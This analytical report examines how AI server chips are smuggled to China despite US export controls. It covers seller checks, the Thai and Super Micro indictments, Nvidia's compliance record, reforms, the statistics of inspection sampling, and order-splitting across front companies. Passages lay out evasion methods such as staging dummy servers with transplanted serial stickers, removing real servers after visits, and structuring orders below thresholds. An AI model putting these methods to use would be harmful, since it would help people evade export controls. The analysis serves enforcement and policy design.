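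Four sellers carried out checks, but each checked only its direct customer, so only the cloud company checked the dealer acting as the false buyer. If each seller has a 30% chance of recognising a front company, the chance that at least one of four independent checks on the dealer would catch it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. With only one check on the dealer, the chance stays at 30%, and the cloud company probably has the least experience of export law of the four.

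Insisting on knowing the end user from the start would not have helped the server maker much. It would have found the cloud company, which had a real data centre and a truthful certificate. Nobody planned the deceptive resale until after the first sale, so a check before that sale could not have detected it.

On these facts, only the dealer has clearly broken the law. It falls under American jurisdiction because US export rules still apply to the goods when foreign companies resell them. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign company without help from another authority, but a criminal case requires an arrest and usually an extradition. A dealer with no American assets could ignore the fine, close down and start again under another name.

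Sellers also have a financial reason to approve orders quickly. At a 4% margin, the reseller in this chain would give up about $224,000 by turning the order down. If it accepts and the servers end up in Shenzhen, it pays no penalty unless investigators can show that it had knowledge of the diversion.

### An order that the checks stopped

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send AI servers to China through Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* names them as Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. Zheng ran a Hong Kong company that supposedly sold fitness electronics, Kelly ran a consulting and integration business in New York, and English ran an equipment distributor in Georgia. The charges remain allegations. The indictment does not name the server maker or the chip company, but CRN concludes from the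 model number on a purchase order that the two are probably Super Micro and Nvidia.

The purchase order, dated 29 December 2023, was for 232 servers with eight chips each, or 1,856 chips in total. It came to $61,788,560, or about $266,000 per server. The deal has also been reported as worth $170 million. That would buy about 640 servers at the same price, so the figure may include more than this one purchase order.

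The nominal customer was a Thai company. On 26 January 2024, Super Micro replied to English that it was worried the servers would end up in China. Zheng's China-based company was included on the emails about the purchase, but the Thai company was not. Nvidia also had to vet the order, and its employees allegedly said they were suspicious of the sale. Super Micro then put the order on hold and returned the partial payment.

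The checks that worked here went beyond the order documents. Super Micro noticed who was and was not taking part in the correspondence, and Nvidia's staff also had doubts. Nvidia told CRN that the case "shows that our due diligence process works well", which is a fair claim about this order.

It was also an easy case in some respects, because the order was large enough to attract scrutiny from two companies and the buyers copied a Hong Kong firm on emails to the manufacturer. Better-organised smugglers would have had the Thai company send the emails itself. In the four-sale chain, the cloud company would have passed a check on who sent the emails, because it really was the buyer.

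After being refused once, English allegedly asked the same server maker in April 2024 to export 500 H100s to a different Thai company and supplied an end-user certificate for it. Nvidia says the group received no chips from it. But the seller had to catch every attempt, because a single approved order would have been enough for the buyers to get chips.

In the group's private messages, English said the chips were "like gold" and asked for written assurance that nothing illegal was going on. He said he could not risk losing his partnership with the server maker. This assurance would have given him something to show an investigator, but no new information about where the servers were going. It also wouldn't protect someone who already had good reason to disbelieve it.

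In early 2024, BIS separately received an anonymous email about English's company, with screenshots of the correspondence. The arrests came two years later, after border officers stopped Kelly at Newark airport in February 2026 and found the messages on his phone.

### A customer that BIS could not find

In another case, a seller completed a sale of H100s on the understanding that the end user was Metacarbon, a company in Singapore, but BIS could not find the company.

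How bad this failure was depends on what the seller could have learned at the time. Anyone can search Singapore's public company register online. If Metacarbon was not on it, a search would have exposed the lie within minutes. If the company was registered but had no staff or premises, a search would have made it look genuine, and someone would have had to visit the address to find out the truth. Screening the name against government lists would not have helped in either case, because a company that barely exists would not have had a chance to be listed.

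In the Thai case, Super Micro grew suspicious because the named customer was missing from the emails about its own order. A seller could have tested Metacarbon by asking to speak to someone there who could describe the data centre and explain why it needed the chips. This check costs little compared with even one server, and it is surprising that not all sellers do it routinely.

### Nvidia's compliance record

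Nvidia sees more of the trade than any reseller, and it can refuse to supply chips for an order, as the Thai case shows. But for a long time it publicly doubted that smuggling was a problem. In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", pointing out that a single Nvidia Blackwell system weighed nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews.com, argues that the company grew by selling to everyone and never needed to know where its chips ended up.

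Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, said that the company's review of Megaspeed, the Singapore importer whose ownership C4ADS examined, had raised no red flags, even though Megaspeed had no revenue and its ownership was unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). BIS's guidance lists a customer with little or no business background as a red flag, although a new cloud company may well have no revenue before it owns any servers. Sellers also need to resolve unclear ownership, because the law depends on where the parent company has its headquarters.

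Teter ordered a halt to sales to Megaspeed in October 2025. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating the company. Huang says he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

Nvidia's checks came under wider criticism after reports in early October 2026. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) says US officials had highlighted gaps in the company's due diligence over smuggling. Nvidia had defended the process in March, and Huang still called its compliance procedures "strong" when he appeared before Congress in December.

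House members questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, under oath for more than 11 hours on 1 December. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he could not recall what due diligence Nvidia had done on Megaspeed, how many chips it had sold the company or why it had stopped selling to it. He said that Teter was responsible for export compliance and customer checks. The committee's Republican majority wrote the summary, which is plainly hostile. Still, a chief executive who knows so little about a customer at the centre of a smuggling investigation can't have been supervising the checks closely.

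Teter's own interview the next day raised more practical concerns. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports three statements that bear on how the checks work:

- Since November, Nvidia had blocked sales to companies associated with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, but it may not have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia.
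- In 2025, Teter might not have regarded a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as an indication of smuggling.
- Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use two reported front companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, as go-betweens for H200 sales to China. Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered.

The first may be the most serious. If Nvidia blocks a customer but doesn't tell server makers, the customer can still order the same chips from one of them, unless Nvidia also vets that order. The second, a gap of 50 chips, would amount to about six servers and could be an inventory mistake, but it would still be a reason to inquire. Diversion within China matters a good deal too, because the H200 licences forbid sales to military buyers there.

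A conflict of interest at the top of a company can also weaken its customer checks. Employees who screen customers are in a difficult position if the chief executive has an undisclosed private relationship with one of those customers.

Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he conceded people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026), described the supply chain as very complicated.

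In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) announced that Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. Its board has also set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. The committee may matter more, because compliance staff can take concerns about the chief executive to it. Huang does not say whom the new compliance officer will report to.

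In a carefully worded defence, Huang also wrote that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it believed was sending them to China or would do so. The legal standard for knowledge is broader, and can cover a company that was aware of a high probability that a customer was a smuggler and carried on selling to it, even if the company did not believe it was one.

On 4 December the chairmen of two House committees accused Huang of "willful blindness to his role in our national security". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". "Willful blindness" echoes the legal rule against deliberately avoiding facts, but the chairmen's charge was political. To prove knowledge, investigators would need evidence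 of what information Nvidia's staff had when they approved a particular sale.

### Proposals that would change sellers' incentives

At the Senate hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Most proposals for better customer checks are based on the assumption that they can't, at least while sellers face so few consequences for not knowing who their buyers are.

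The most direct remedy is to sell only to operators that the government has approved. BIS already has such a programme, Data Center Validated End User, whose members must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. If membership had been compulsory for all buyers abroad, including those buying resold servers, the dealer in the four-sale chain could not have bought the servers lawfully, and the cloud company would have known to refuse. A front company would have to get past officials once instead of looking for the least careful reseller.

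Requiring approval would mainly burden small buyers. Universities, start-ups and local data centres might wait months or have to rent from a large cloud company that is already approved. BIS would also need many more staff. The administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still be too little. Approval could also become outdated, because a company can change hands or take on a new customer the following year.

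Avellar and Grunewald propose requiring exporters to carry out enhanced checks in high-risk cases, with accredited private auditors confirming that the checks were done. Exporters would identify the buyer's ultimate owners, executives and large shareholders, then use software to search corporate records for their links to restricted companies. Avellar and Grunewald rate both the checks and the audits as medium in effectiveness, meaning that a sophisticated buyer could still evade them. They rate a simple comparison between the order and the buyer's line of business as low. It would have flagged Janford, the supposed real estate company, but probably not Earthmade, which advertised servers.

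No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. If exporters choose and pay their own auditors, one who finds too many problems may lose business, so BIS would have to inspect the auditors and withdraw accreditation from lenient ones. The scheme would also depend on exporters reporting which customers had bought enough chips to require an audit. BIS could find omissions by comparing those reports with licences and shipping records. But a domestic sale like Lenovo's first to Hao Global produces neither, so BIS would miss it unless the rules covered such sales separately.

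To get a surety bond, the buyer arranges for a financial company, usually an insurer, to guarantee a sum that the government can collect if the chips turn up where they should not be. This company, the surety, then tries to recover the money from the buyer and bears the loss if it can't, so it has a strong reason to find out in advance who the buyer is and what the buyer owns. A shell company with no assets would have trouble getting a bond.

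The difficulty is deciding how large the bond should be. To deter a buyer who cares only about money, the expected loss has to exceed the gain from diversion:

probability of detection × bond > gain from diversion

Smugglers can gain up to $2.25 million, before their own costs, on a B300 server that costs $550,000 in the United States and sells for $2.8 million in China. With a 50% chance of detection, the bond would have to be about $4.5 million to offset that gain, or eight times the price of the server. If the surety charged 2% of that a year, an honest buyer would pay $90,000 annually for each machine. In late 2025, when the gap between Chinese and American prices was only about $70,000, a bond of $140,000 would have been enough. A fixed bond could become too small within a year of being adopted, and it would fall further short if the chance of detection were below 50%.

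Rewards for whistleblowers would probably be the cheapest of these measures. Several cases began with tips, often from people who could see facts that the documents hid. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced a bill in 2025 to create a reward programme at BIS.

If a sale the size of the Thai purchase order went through and led to the maximum civil penalty of about $124 million, twice the sale's value, a reward on the SEC's terms would be between $12 million and $37 million. That is enough to tempt a warehouse manager, or even a member of the conspiracy, to report the sale. It would also attract false and speculative reports, which BIS would have to sort through. There would be no money for a reward if the guilty company had no assets that the United States could reach.

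Stricter liability is the most far-reaching proposal. Congress could make sellers liable whenever their chips reached a prohibited buyer, even if they didn't know, or it could require them to take reasonable steps to identify the final user. Either rule would remove the legal advantage of knowing nothing about one's customers. Nvidia and the large server makers would then have a reason to drop careless resellers, write tracking requirements into their contracts and pay for checks further down the supply chain.

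Honest sellers would also face penalties for frauds that no reasonable check could have revealed. Many would avoid risky places altogether. They might act as Nvidia reportedly did in November 2026, when it told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, days after the government announced a new licence requirement for all four (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations*, 2026). Such a halt blocks legitimate customers as well as front companies. A duty to take reasonable steps seems better, because it rewards careful sellers and doesn't punish them for frauds they couldn't have avoided, though courts and BIS would have to work out what is reasonable for a small reseller.

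The industry mainly objects that the burden would drive customers away from American products. Huang told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. In January 2025, Nvidia similarly argued that the AI Diffusion Rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. The objection has some merit against slow approvals, which could lead ordinary buyers in Southeast Asia to turn to Chinese chips. It is weaker against whistleblower rewards or telephone calls to end users, which hardly inconvenience honest customers.

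Huang also argues that no company can stop smuggling alone and that government and industry have to share information. The government knows things sellers can't, such as which front companies are under investigation. But when Teter asked BIS enforcement officials about Megaspeed, they told him it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an open investigation. They had reason to be cautious, since a seller might warn its customer, but without that information the seller may keep supplying a company under investigation.

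Liability, audits and rewards all depend on the government pursuing the violations it learns about. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* quotes a source who said that "cases died inside Commerce" and reports that the department's investigators turned to the FBI. The accusation comes from insiders, but if it is true, tougher rules for sellers would achieve little until the department was willing to enforce them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

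## Why on-site inspections are easy to evade

A seller that doubts a customer's paperwork can send someone to look at the servers. Super Micro did so in August 2025, and its compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working replicas and that the real machines had already gone to China.

The buyer controls the building and the people in it during an on-site inspection, and usually knows the date of the visit. An inspector should still be harder to deceive than a clerk reading an end-user certificate.

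### Who inspects, and how often

BIS calls its visits end-use checks. It carries out pre-licence checks before deciding on an application and post-shipment verifications after the goods arrive. Export control officers, BIS employees posted to American embassies and consulates, do many of these checks, and BIS also sends agents from the United States on short trips. BIS has no police powers abroad, so its staff need the cooperation of the company and usually the host government. If BIS can't complete a check, it can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes further purchases harder.

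Server makers also inspect some customers, and prosecutors in the Taiwan B300 case described a rule requiring inspections for larger orders. Nvidia visits customers too. In 2025 it said its staff had been to several of Megaspeed's sites and found no reason to suspect diversion.

BIS has few people to carry out inspections. In the mid-2020s it had around a dozen export control officers abroad, and for years a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. In fiscal year 2023 BIS completed about 1,500 end-use checks across all types of controlled goods. Even if every check had been on AI servers and had examined 100 chips, BIS would have inspected about 150,000 chips, or 2.5% of the six million that Nvidia expected to sell in 2025.

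The bureau's budget was about $191 million in fiscal year 2025 and about $235 million in 2026, so the $450 million requested for 2027 would nearly double it. Avellar and Grunewald blame BIS's difficulties with its existing checks on outdated technology and a small budget. The workload is also growing, because far more chip exports to Southeast Asia have needed a licence since November 2026, and any of those applications could require a visit.

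### What a visit can establish

In the thorough inspection that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the company sends the inspectors several documents before the visit: its export licence, its end-use statement, a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the logs that record the chips' arrival. It also names the staff who will meet them. On site, the inspectors pick a random sample of chips, read the serial numbers and compare them with the list and with the data centre's own equipment database. They take photographs stamped with the time and place, then write a report on any discrepancies.

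To tell whether chips are missing, an inspector needs to know how many should be on site. BIS has quantities from licence applications and export filings, but these cover everything shipped to a customer, and some of those chips may since have been moved legitimately. Its general record-keeping rules don't require buyers to keep an inventory. Even without one, an inspector can still notice that a building is far too small for the number of chips it supposedly holds.

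A visit may have to settle four different matters:

- **Are there enough boxes?** An inspector can find out by counting.
- **Are they the right ones?** This takes serial numbers, and a record of them that the buyer did not write.
- **Do they work?** Someone has to switch them on.
- **Will they stay?** No single visit can settle this, because the servers may leave after the inspector does.

Passing one inspection check is weak evidence that a shipment would pass the next. Empty server cases can pass a count, and empty cases with genuine serial number stickers can also pass a serial number check. A working server in a data centre would pass both, but it could be in Shenzhen a month later.

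### The Super Micro insider case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men connected with Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the company's Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty, but the case against Liaw and Chang remains unproven.

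The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment, which alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call only Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as though for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The group allegedly used encrypted messages to agree how many servers to order and where in China to deliver them.

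Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That figure is the value of the sales, though news reports often treat it as the value smuggled. Prosecutors give a figure for diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went on to China. At $280,000 to $550,000 per server, $510 million would buy roughly 930 to 1,800 servers, and $2.5 billion would buy 4,500 to 8,900.

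That burst may have been timed deliberately. The AI Diffusion Rule, due to take effect on 15 May 2025, would have restricted exports to much of Southeast Asia, so a group that relied on a buyer there had a reason to hurry.

Super Micro's compliance team responded to Company-1's growing orders by putting holds on shipments and starting audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment accuses Liaw and Chang of working to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during the audits. He also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space for everything it was buying.

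The August 2025 audit included a warehouse that Company-1 rented. Prosecutors say that over the course of the scheme the group set out thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working physical copies of Super Micro machines. The count of 2,107 comes from the indictment, as reported by EconoTimes. EconoTimes also reports that one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. It is unclear whether this was the auditor Chang is said to have chosen.

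The total may have been an accurate count of objects that looked like servers, but the setting should have worried the auditors more than the total reassured them. Real servers in that quantity would have been worth between $600 million and $1.2 billion, and a company that spends that much on AI servers normally wants them running. The false leases could have supported a claim that the machines were waiting to be installed.

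In December 2025 the Commerce Department carried out its own post-shipment verification, and the group allegedly used some of the same replicas again. On 18 December, the day before the inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker unpacking the replicas. The two men used a hair dryer to soften the glue on labels and serial-number stickers so they could peel them off in one piece and stick them in new places. They then packed the replicas in Super Micro's boxes. During the inspection, Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

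Prosecutors have not said whether the replicas fooled the Commerce officials. A grand jury indicted the three men three months after the inspection, but by then at least $510 million worth of servers had been in China for most of a year.

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). EconoTimes dates the written plea agreement 12 November, which may be why some reports place the plea in November. He admitted four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The March indictment contained only three counts against him.

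The agreement requires Sun to give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask, so he could become a witness against Liaw. He is under home detention in New York until his sentencing on 8 September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Prosecutors say Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

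Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the accused men had deceived the company too. Gerut (2026) reported in August that an investigation led by the company's board found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who had left by then.

If the allegations are true, the inspections were weak from the start because the auditors worked for Super Micro, the company making the sales, and one of its founders wanted those sales to go through. The compliance team had been suspicious enough to stop shipments, but more powerful people in the company could influence who carried out the inspections and what they saw.

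### Real servers, removed after the visit

Smugglers can also pass an inspection with real servers. The Information, citing unnamed sources, described how this might work in a December 2025 report on DeepSeek's chips. According to the report, buyers installed servers in data centres in countries where the sale was allowed, and the suppliers' representatives came to inspect them. After the inspectors left, workers dismantled the servers and sent the parts to China. Nvidia disputed the report, and no court has examined it.

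If the account is accurate, the inspectors did nothing wrong during the inspection. However carefully they examined the equipment, they would have found the right number of working machines with genuine serial numbers.

This method is slower than staging replicas, because the servers must sit in a data centre until the visit is over, but the delay costs little compared with the profit. A B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts. If space and power cost $200 per kilowatt per month, hosting one server for two months costs about $5,600, plus the labour of installing and removing it. The possible gain on that server was over $2 million in November 2026.

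The buyer also does not have to plan any of this at the start. The cloud company in the four-sale example would have passed an inspection on any day before it decided to sell.

### How much a sample can reveal

Inspectors seldom have time to examine every machine, so they check a sample. Suppose that a share *f* of the units are fake and that a check on a fake unit exposes it with probability *q*. A check on a randomly chosen unit then detects the fraud with probability *fq*, since the inspector has to pick a fake and also recognise it. The chance that the check finds nothing is 1 − *fq*. If the inspector makes *n* independent checks, the chance that they all find nothing is (1 − *fq*)ⁿ, and so:

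probability of detection = 1 − (1 − *fq*)ⁿ

If half the servers in a warehouse are fake (*f* = 0.5) and checking a fake always exposes it (*q* = 1), an inspector who checks ten servers has a 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, chance of detecting a fake. If the inspector only reads the labels and spots a transferred label one time in fifty (*q* = 0.02), the chance falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Reaching 95% would take about 300 of these label checks, compared with five perfect ones.

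This formula depends on *f* and *q* only through their product. A smuggler who removes 1% of the servers and faces perfect checks is therefore as hard to catch as one who replaces half of them and faces inspectors who only read labels. Sampling is good at exposing wholesale fraud but poor at finding small losses. To have a 95% chance of noticing 50 chips missing from a stock of 5,000, an inspector would have to ask for about 300 chips by serial number.

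The formula also gives an odd result for the August 2025 audit, which allegedly ended with every machine accounted for. If all 2,107 machines were replicas and an honest auditor read every label, with the same one-in-fifty chance of spotting each fake, the probability of missing all of them would be 0.98²¹⁰⁷, which is less than one in a billion billion.

A corrupt auditor would explain this, because someone who does not want to find fakes has a *q* of zero. But an honest auditor could fail in the same way. The formula assumes that each check is an independent chance to notice something, which isn't true when the replicas are all built to one pattern and their stickers are all moved by one method. An inspector who can't tell the first moved sticker from an untouched one probably won't be able to tell the thousandth either.

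In the extreme case, the inspector can recognise either every fake or none of them. The probability of detection is then *q* × (1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ), which can never exceed *q* however many labels the inspector reads. With half the units fake and *q* = 0.02, the difference is large:

| Labels checked | Chance of detection if checks are independent | Chance of detection if all fakes are alike |
|---|---|---|
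| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 2% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 2% |

Most real frauds probably fall between the two columns. People who move stickers by hand make mistakes, and an inspector who reads a thousand labels may find a torn one or the same number twice. Still, the benefit of reading more labels shrinks quickly if the fakes are good.

Adding a different kind of test helps far more than repeating the same one. Suppose that reading labels has a 2% chance of exposing the fraud and that switching on a few machines has a 90% chance. If the two tests fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98 × 0.1, or about 90%, and nearly all of that comes from switching the machines on.

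### Which changes address which failure

The two cases failed at different points, so no single reform would have fixed both.

| Failure | Change | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas that can't run | Switch on units that the inspector picks | Boxed servers in a warehouse without enough power |
| Transferred labels | Look for tampering, and have the chip prove its identity | Servers removed later |
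| An impostor answering questions | Check staff against names and credentials sent in advance | A genuine employee who lies |
| An auditor under someone's influence | Let BIS or another outside body choose the auditor | Bribery, and a shortage of qualified auditors |
| Real servers removed after a visit | Return without notice | Chips that left before the second visit |

In the Super Micro case, the most useful change would have been for inspectors to switch the servers on. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors physically probe equipment to confirm that it works. They also suggest a stronger test for units flagged by a serial number check. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret cryptographic key. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to compute a reply. The computer then verifies that only that chip could have produced the reply,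 so moving a sticker with a hair dryer would not help anyone pass the test.

Servers in a warehouse are hard to test because they are in boxes. An eight-chip server needs strong cooling and as much power as several homes, and few warehouses can supply this for more than a handful at once. An inspector could choose five at random and have them run one after another. If half the stock were fake, this would have about a 97% chance of revealing the fraud. BIS could also treat boxed servers as unverified until the buyer installs them, which would discourage buyers from leaving them in storage.

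Checking identities takes little effort, and Sun's alleged impersonation of a legal assistant shows why it is worth doing. Inspectors can compare the people they meet with the list the company sent, and call the law firm at a number they found themselves. These checks would not have exposed the replicas directly, but an unexplained stranger answering questions about the stock would give inspectors good reason to open boxes.

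An independent auditor is harder to arrange. Super Micro could have sent a team that reported to its board's audit committee and was chosen without the Taiwan office's involvement. An outside auditor would be better still, provided the seller does not choose it.

Unannounced inspections are harder to evade because staging takes time. The cameras recorded Sun preparing the replicas the day before the Commerce inspection, so officials who arrived a day earlier might have found replicas without the right stickers. However, BIS often has to arrange its visits with a foreign government, and the company can learn of them in advance. A buyer can also keep inspectors waiting at the gate. Sellers can more easily make surprise visits because they can write a right to enter without notice into the sales contract and stop deliveries if the customer refuses.

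Unannounced repeat visits are the only change in the table that deals with real servers installed for show. If the servers leave soon after the first visit, inspectors will find them missing on any later visit. But if only one site in ten gets a second visit, nine out of ten such schemes will succeed, and a smuggler who expects to make $2 million per server may accept those odds. The second visit also comes too late to save the chips that have gone, though it can stop the next delivery.

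How soon inspectors return therefore matters. In the spring of 2025, servers worth $510 million allegedly went to China in about three weeks, or about $24 million a day. A check in May instead of August would not have recovered those machines, but it might have stopped later orders. Video and electronic location checks cost less than a visit, so inspectors could use them to help decide when to return.

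### Where inspections are worth the cost

Avellar and Grunewald discuss the Super Micro case but still rate on-site inspections "high" for effectiveness, which on their scale means that even a well-resourced buyer with links to a state would find a visit hard to evade. The rating is their own untested judgement. It also assumes a thorough visit in which inspectors check stickers for tampering and make sure the equipment runs. The August audit, as prosecutors describe it, was nothing like that, so the case is strong evidence against counting boxes but much weaker evidence against inspections in general.

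Even an inspection that smugglers pass can hurt them. They have to build replicas, rent a warehouse, forge leases and find people willing to play a part, which costs money and creates witnesses and records. The footage of two men with a hair dryer also helps prosecutors prove that a defendant acted wilfully, because it is difficult to explain as a misunderstanding of the export rules.

Inspecting the data centre that a buyer of AI chips has named reveals little about a second building that the buyer has not mentioned. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected the facilities that Iraq had declared and failed to detect its secret weapons programme. The agency later began to plan its inspections around a wide range of information about each country. Shipping records, electricity use and tips from employees could help BIS decide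 where to look.

Avellar and Grunewald would reserve visits for high-risk exports because they take so much labour. Whether a visit is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the order. If sending two inspectors abroad for a few days costs $50,000, that is about 0.01% of the $510 million in servers that Company-1 allegedly sent to China in the spring of 2025, so a visit would be worthwhile even with a small chance of exposing the scheme. For an order of four servers at $280,000 each, the same visit would cost about 4.5% of the price, which is more than a reseller with a 4% margin earns on the whole sale.

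## How small orders add up to thousands of chips

An inspection visit costs about the same for four servers as for four thousand, so sellers and officials tend to check large orders most closely. A smuggler can exploit this by splitting one large purchase among several buyers that seem unrelated.

### Why large orders attract more checks

In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, cites a broker calling himself William who arranged a $120 million purchase in 2024 for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that it triggered a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia.

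*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) describes how a broker prepared for an order of about 2,400 H100s. The broker helped the customer set up a shell company in Malaysia, with its own website and email address, and rented space for the chips in a Malaysian data centre in case Nvidia's staff came to check on them. Some weeks later, the chips left for China.

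The inspection requirement delayed William and cost him rent, but it did not stop him. Twelve orders of 200 chips, at about $10 million per order, might not have triggered an inspection.

Large orders also often require a three-way negotiation between the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia, according to Grunewald and Fist. That gives staff at both suppliers a chance to become suspicious, as they did over the 232 servers supposedly bound for Thailand. But a reseller can often fill an order for ten servers without Nvidia knowing the customer's name.

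Some thresholds are low, like the eight-server inspection rule in the Taiwan B300 case. But such thresholds apply to each customer separately, so a smuggler can stay below them by creating more customers.

### The comparison with bank deposits

Bank customers have long used a similar trick. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, so someone with $50,000 in cash might make six deposits of about $8,300 to avoid a report. This is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the money was obtained legally. Banks must add up deposits that they know one person made on the same day, so money launderers send several people to several banks.

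US export rules likewise forbid splitting orders to fit under an older exemption for low-value shipments, and they prohibit evasion in general. But authorities can see less of chip sales than of bank transactions. Every bank reports to the same Treasury bureau and must also report suspicious patterns below the $10,000 limit. Chip sellers have no general duty to report suspicious orders, and no agency receives a record of every sale, because export filings leave out domestic sales and most resales abroad.

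Chips should be easier to follow than cash in one respect, because every AI chip has a serial number. Once banknotes are in the vault, a bank can't tell which depositor they came from.

### Fifty buyers and 16,000 chips

Suppose a trader in China wants 16,000 H100s and orders them through 50 companies in several countries. Each company buys 40 eight-chip servers at $280,000 each, roughly the price in Greg Lui's alleged purchase. The TPP figures for this example use 15,800 per H100.

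| | One buyer | All 50 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 40 | 2,000 |
| H100 chips | 320 | 16,000 |
| TPP | 5.1 million | 253 million |
| Approximate cost | $11.2 million | $560 million |

The cost could be somewhat lower or higher. In the cases that Epoch AI lists, H100s cost between $25,000 and $37,500 each from the manufacturer, which would put the total at $400 million to $600 million. They resold in China for around $50,000 each, which would bring the total to about $800 million.

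A single buyer's 320 chips would need about 11 years to do the computation used to train the largest version of Llama 3.1. All 16,000 chips would need about 80 days, if the trader could bring them together and make them work as one cluster.

Each of the 50 orders is plausible for a small cloud company. A seller that handles five of them sees five customers spending $11 million each. A $50,000 visit to inspect one buyer would cost less than 0.5% of the order's price, so these orders are large enough to check. But inspecting all the buyers would take 50 visits instead of one. To stay within the eight-server limit in the Taiwan case, the trader would need 250 buyers.

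More buyers also mean more chances of exposure. Suppose checks expose each of the 50 buyers with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that all of them get through is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the trader will very likely lose some chips. But the expected loss is only about 800 chips, compared with 8,000 for a single order of all 16,000 with a 50% chance of exposure.

This advantage disappears if one exposed buyer leads investigators to the rest, perhaps because they all used the same bank account. The whole scheme then has a 92% chance of failing.

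Front companies are cheap to set up. Grunewald and Fist write that someone can typically create one online for a few thousand dollars, within hours or days, while investigators can take years to uncover its purpose. At $3,000 each, 50 companies would cost $150,000, or 0.03% of the price of the servers. Finding people to represent them is harder. Every company needs someone to sign for it, open its bank account and answer the seller's questions, and any of those people could later become a witness.

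### The Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 allowed one recipient to get chips with a total of up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a licence, under BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*. That is about 1,700 H100s, or 212 servers. Buyers in most countries could use the exemption, but companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China could not.

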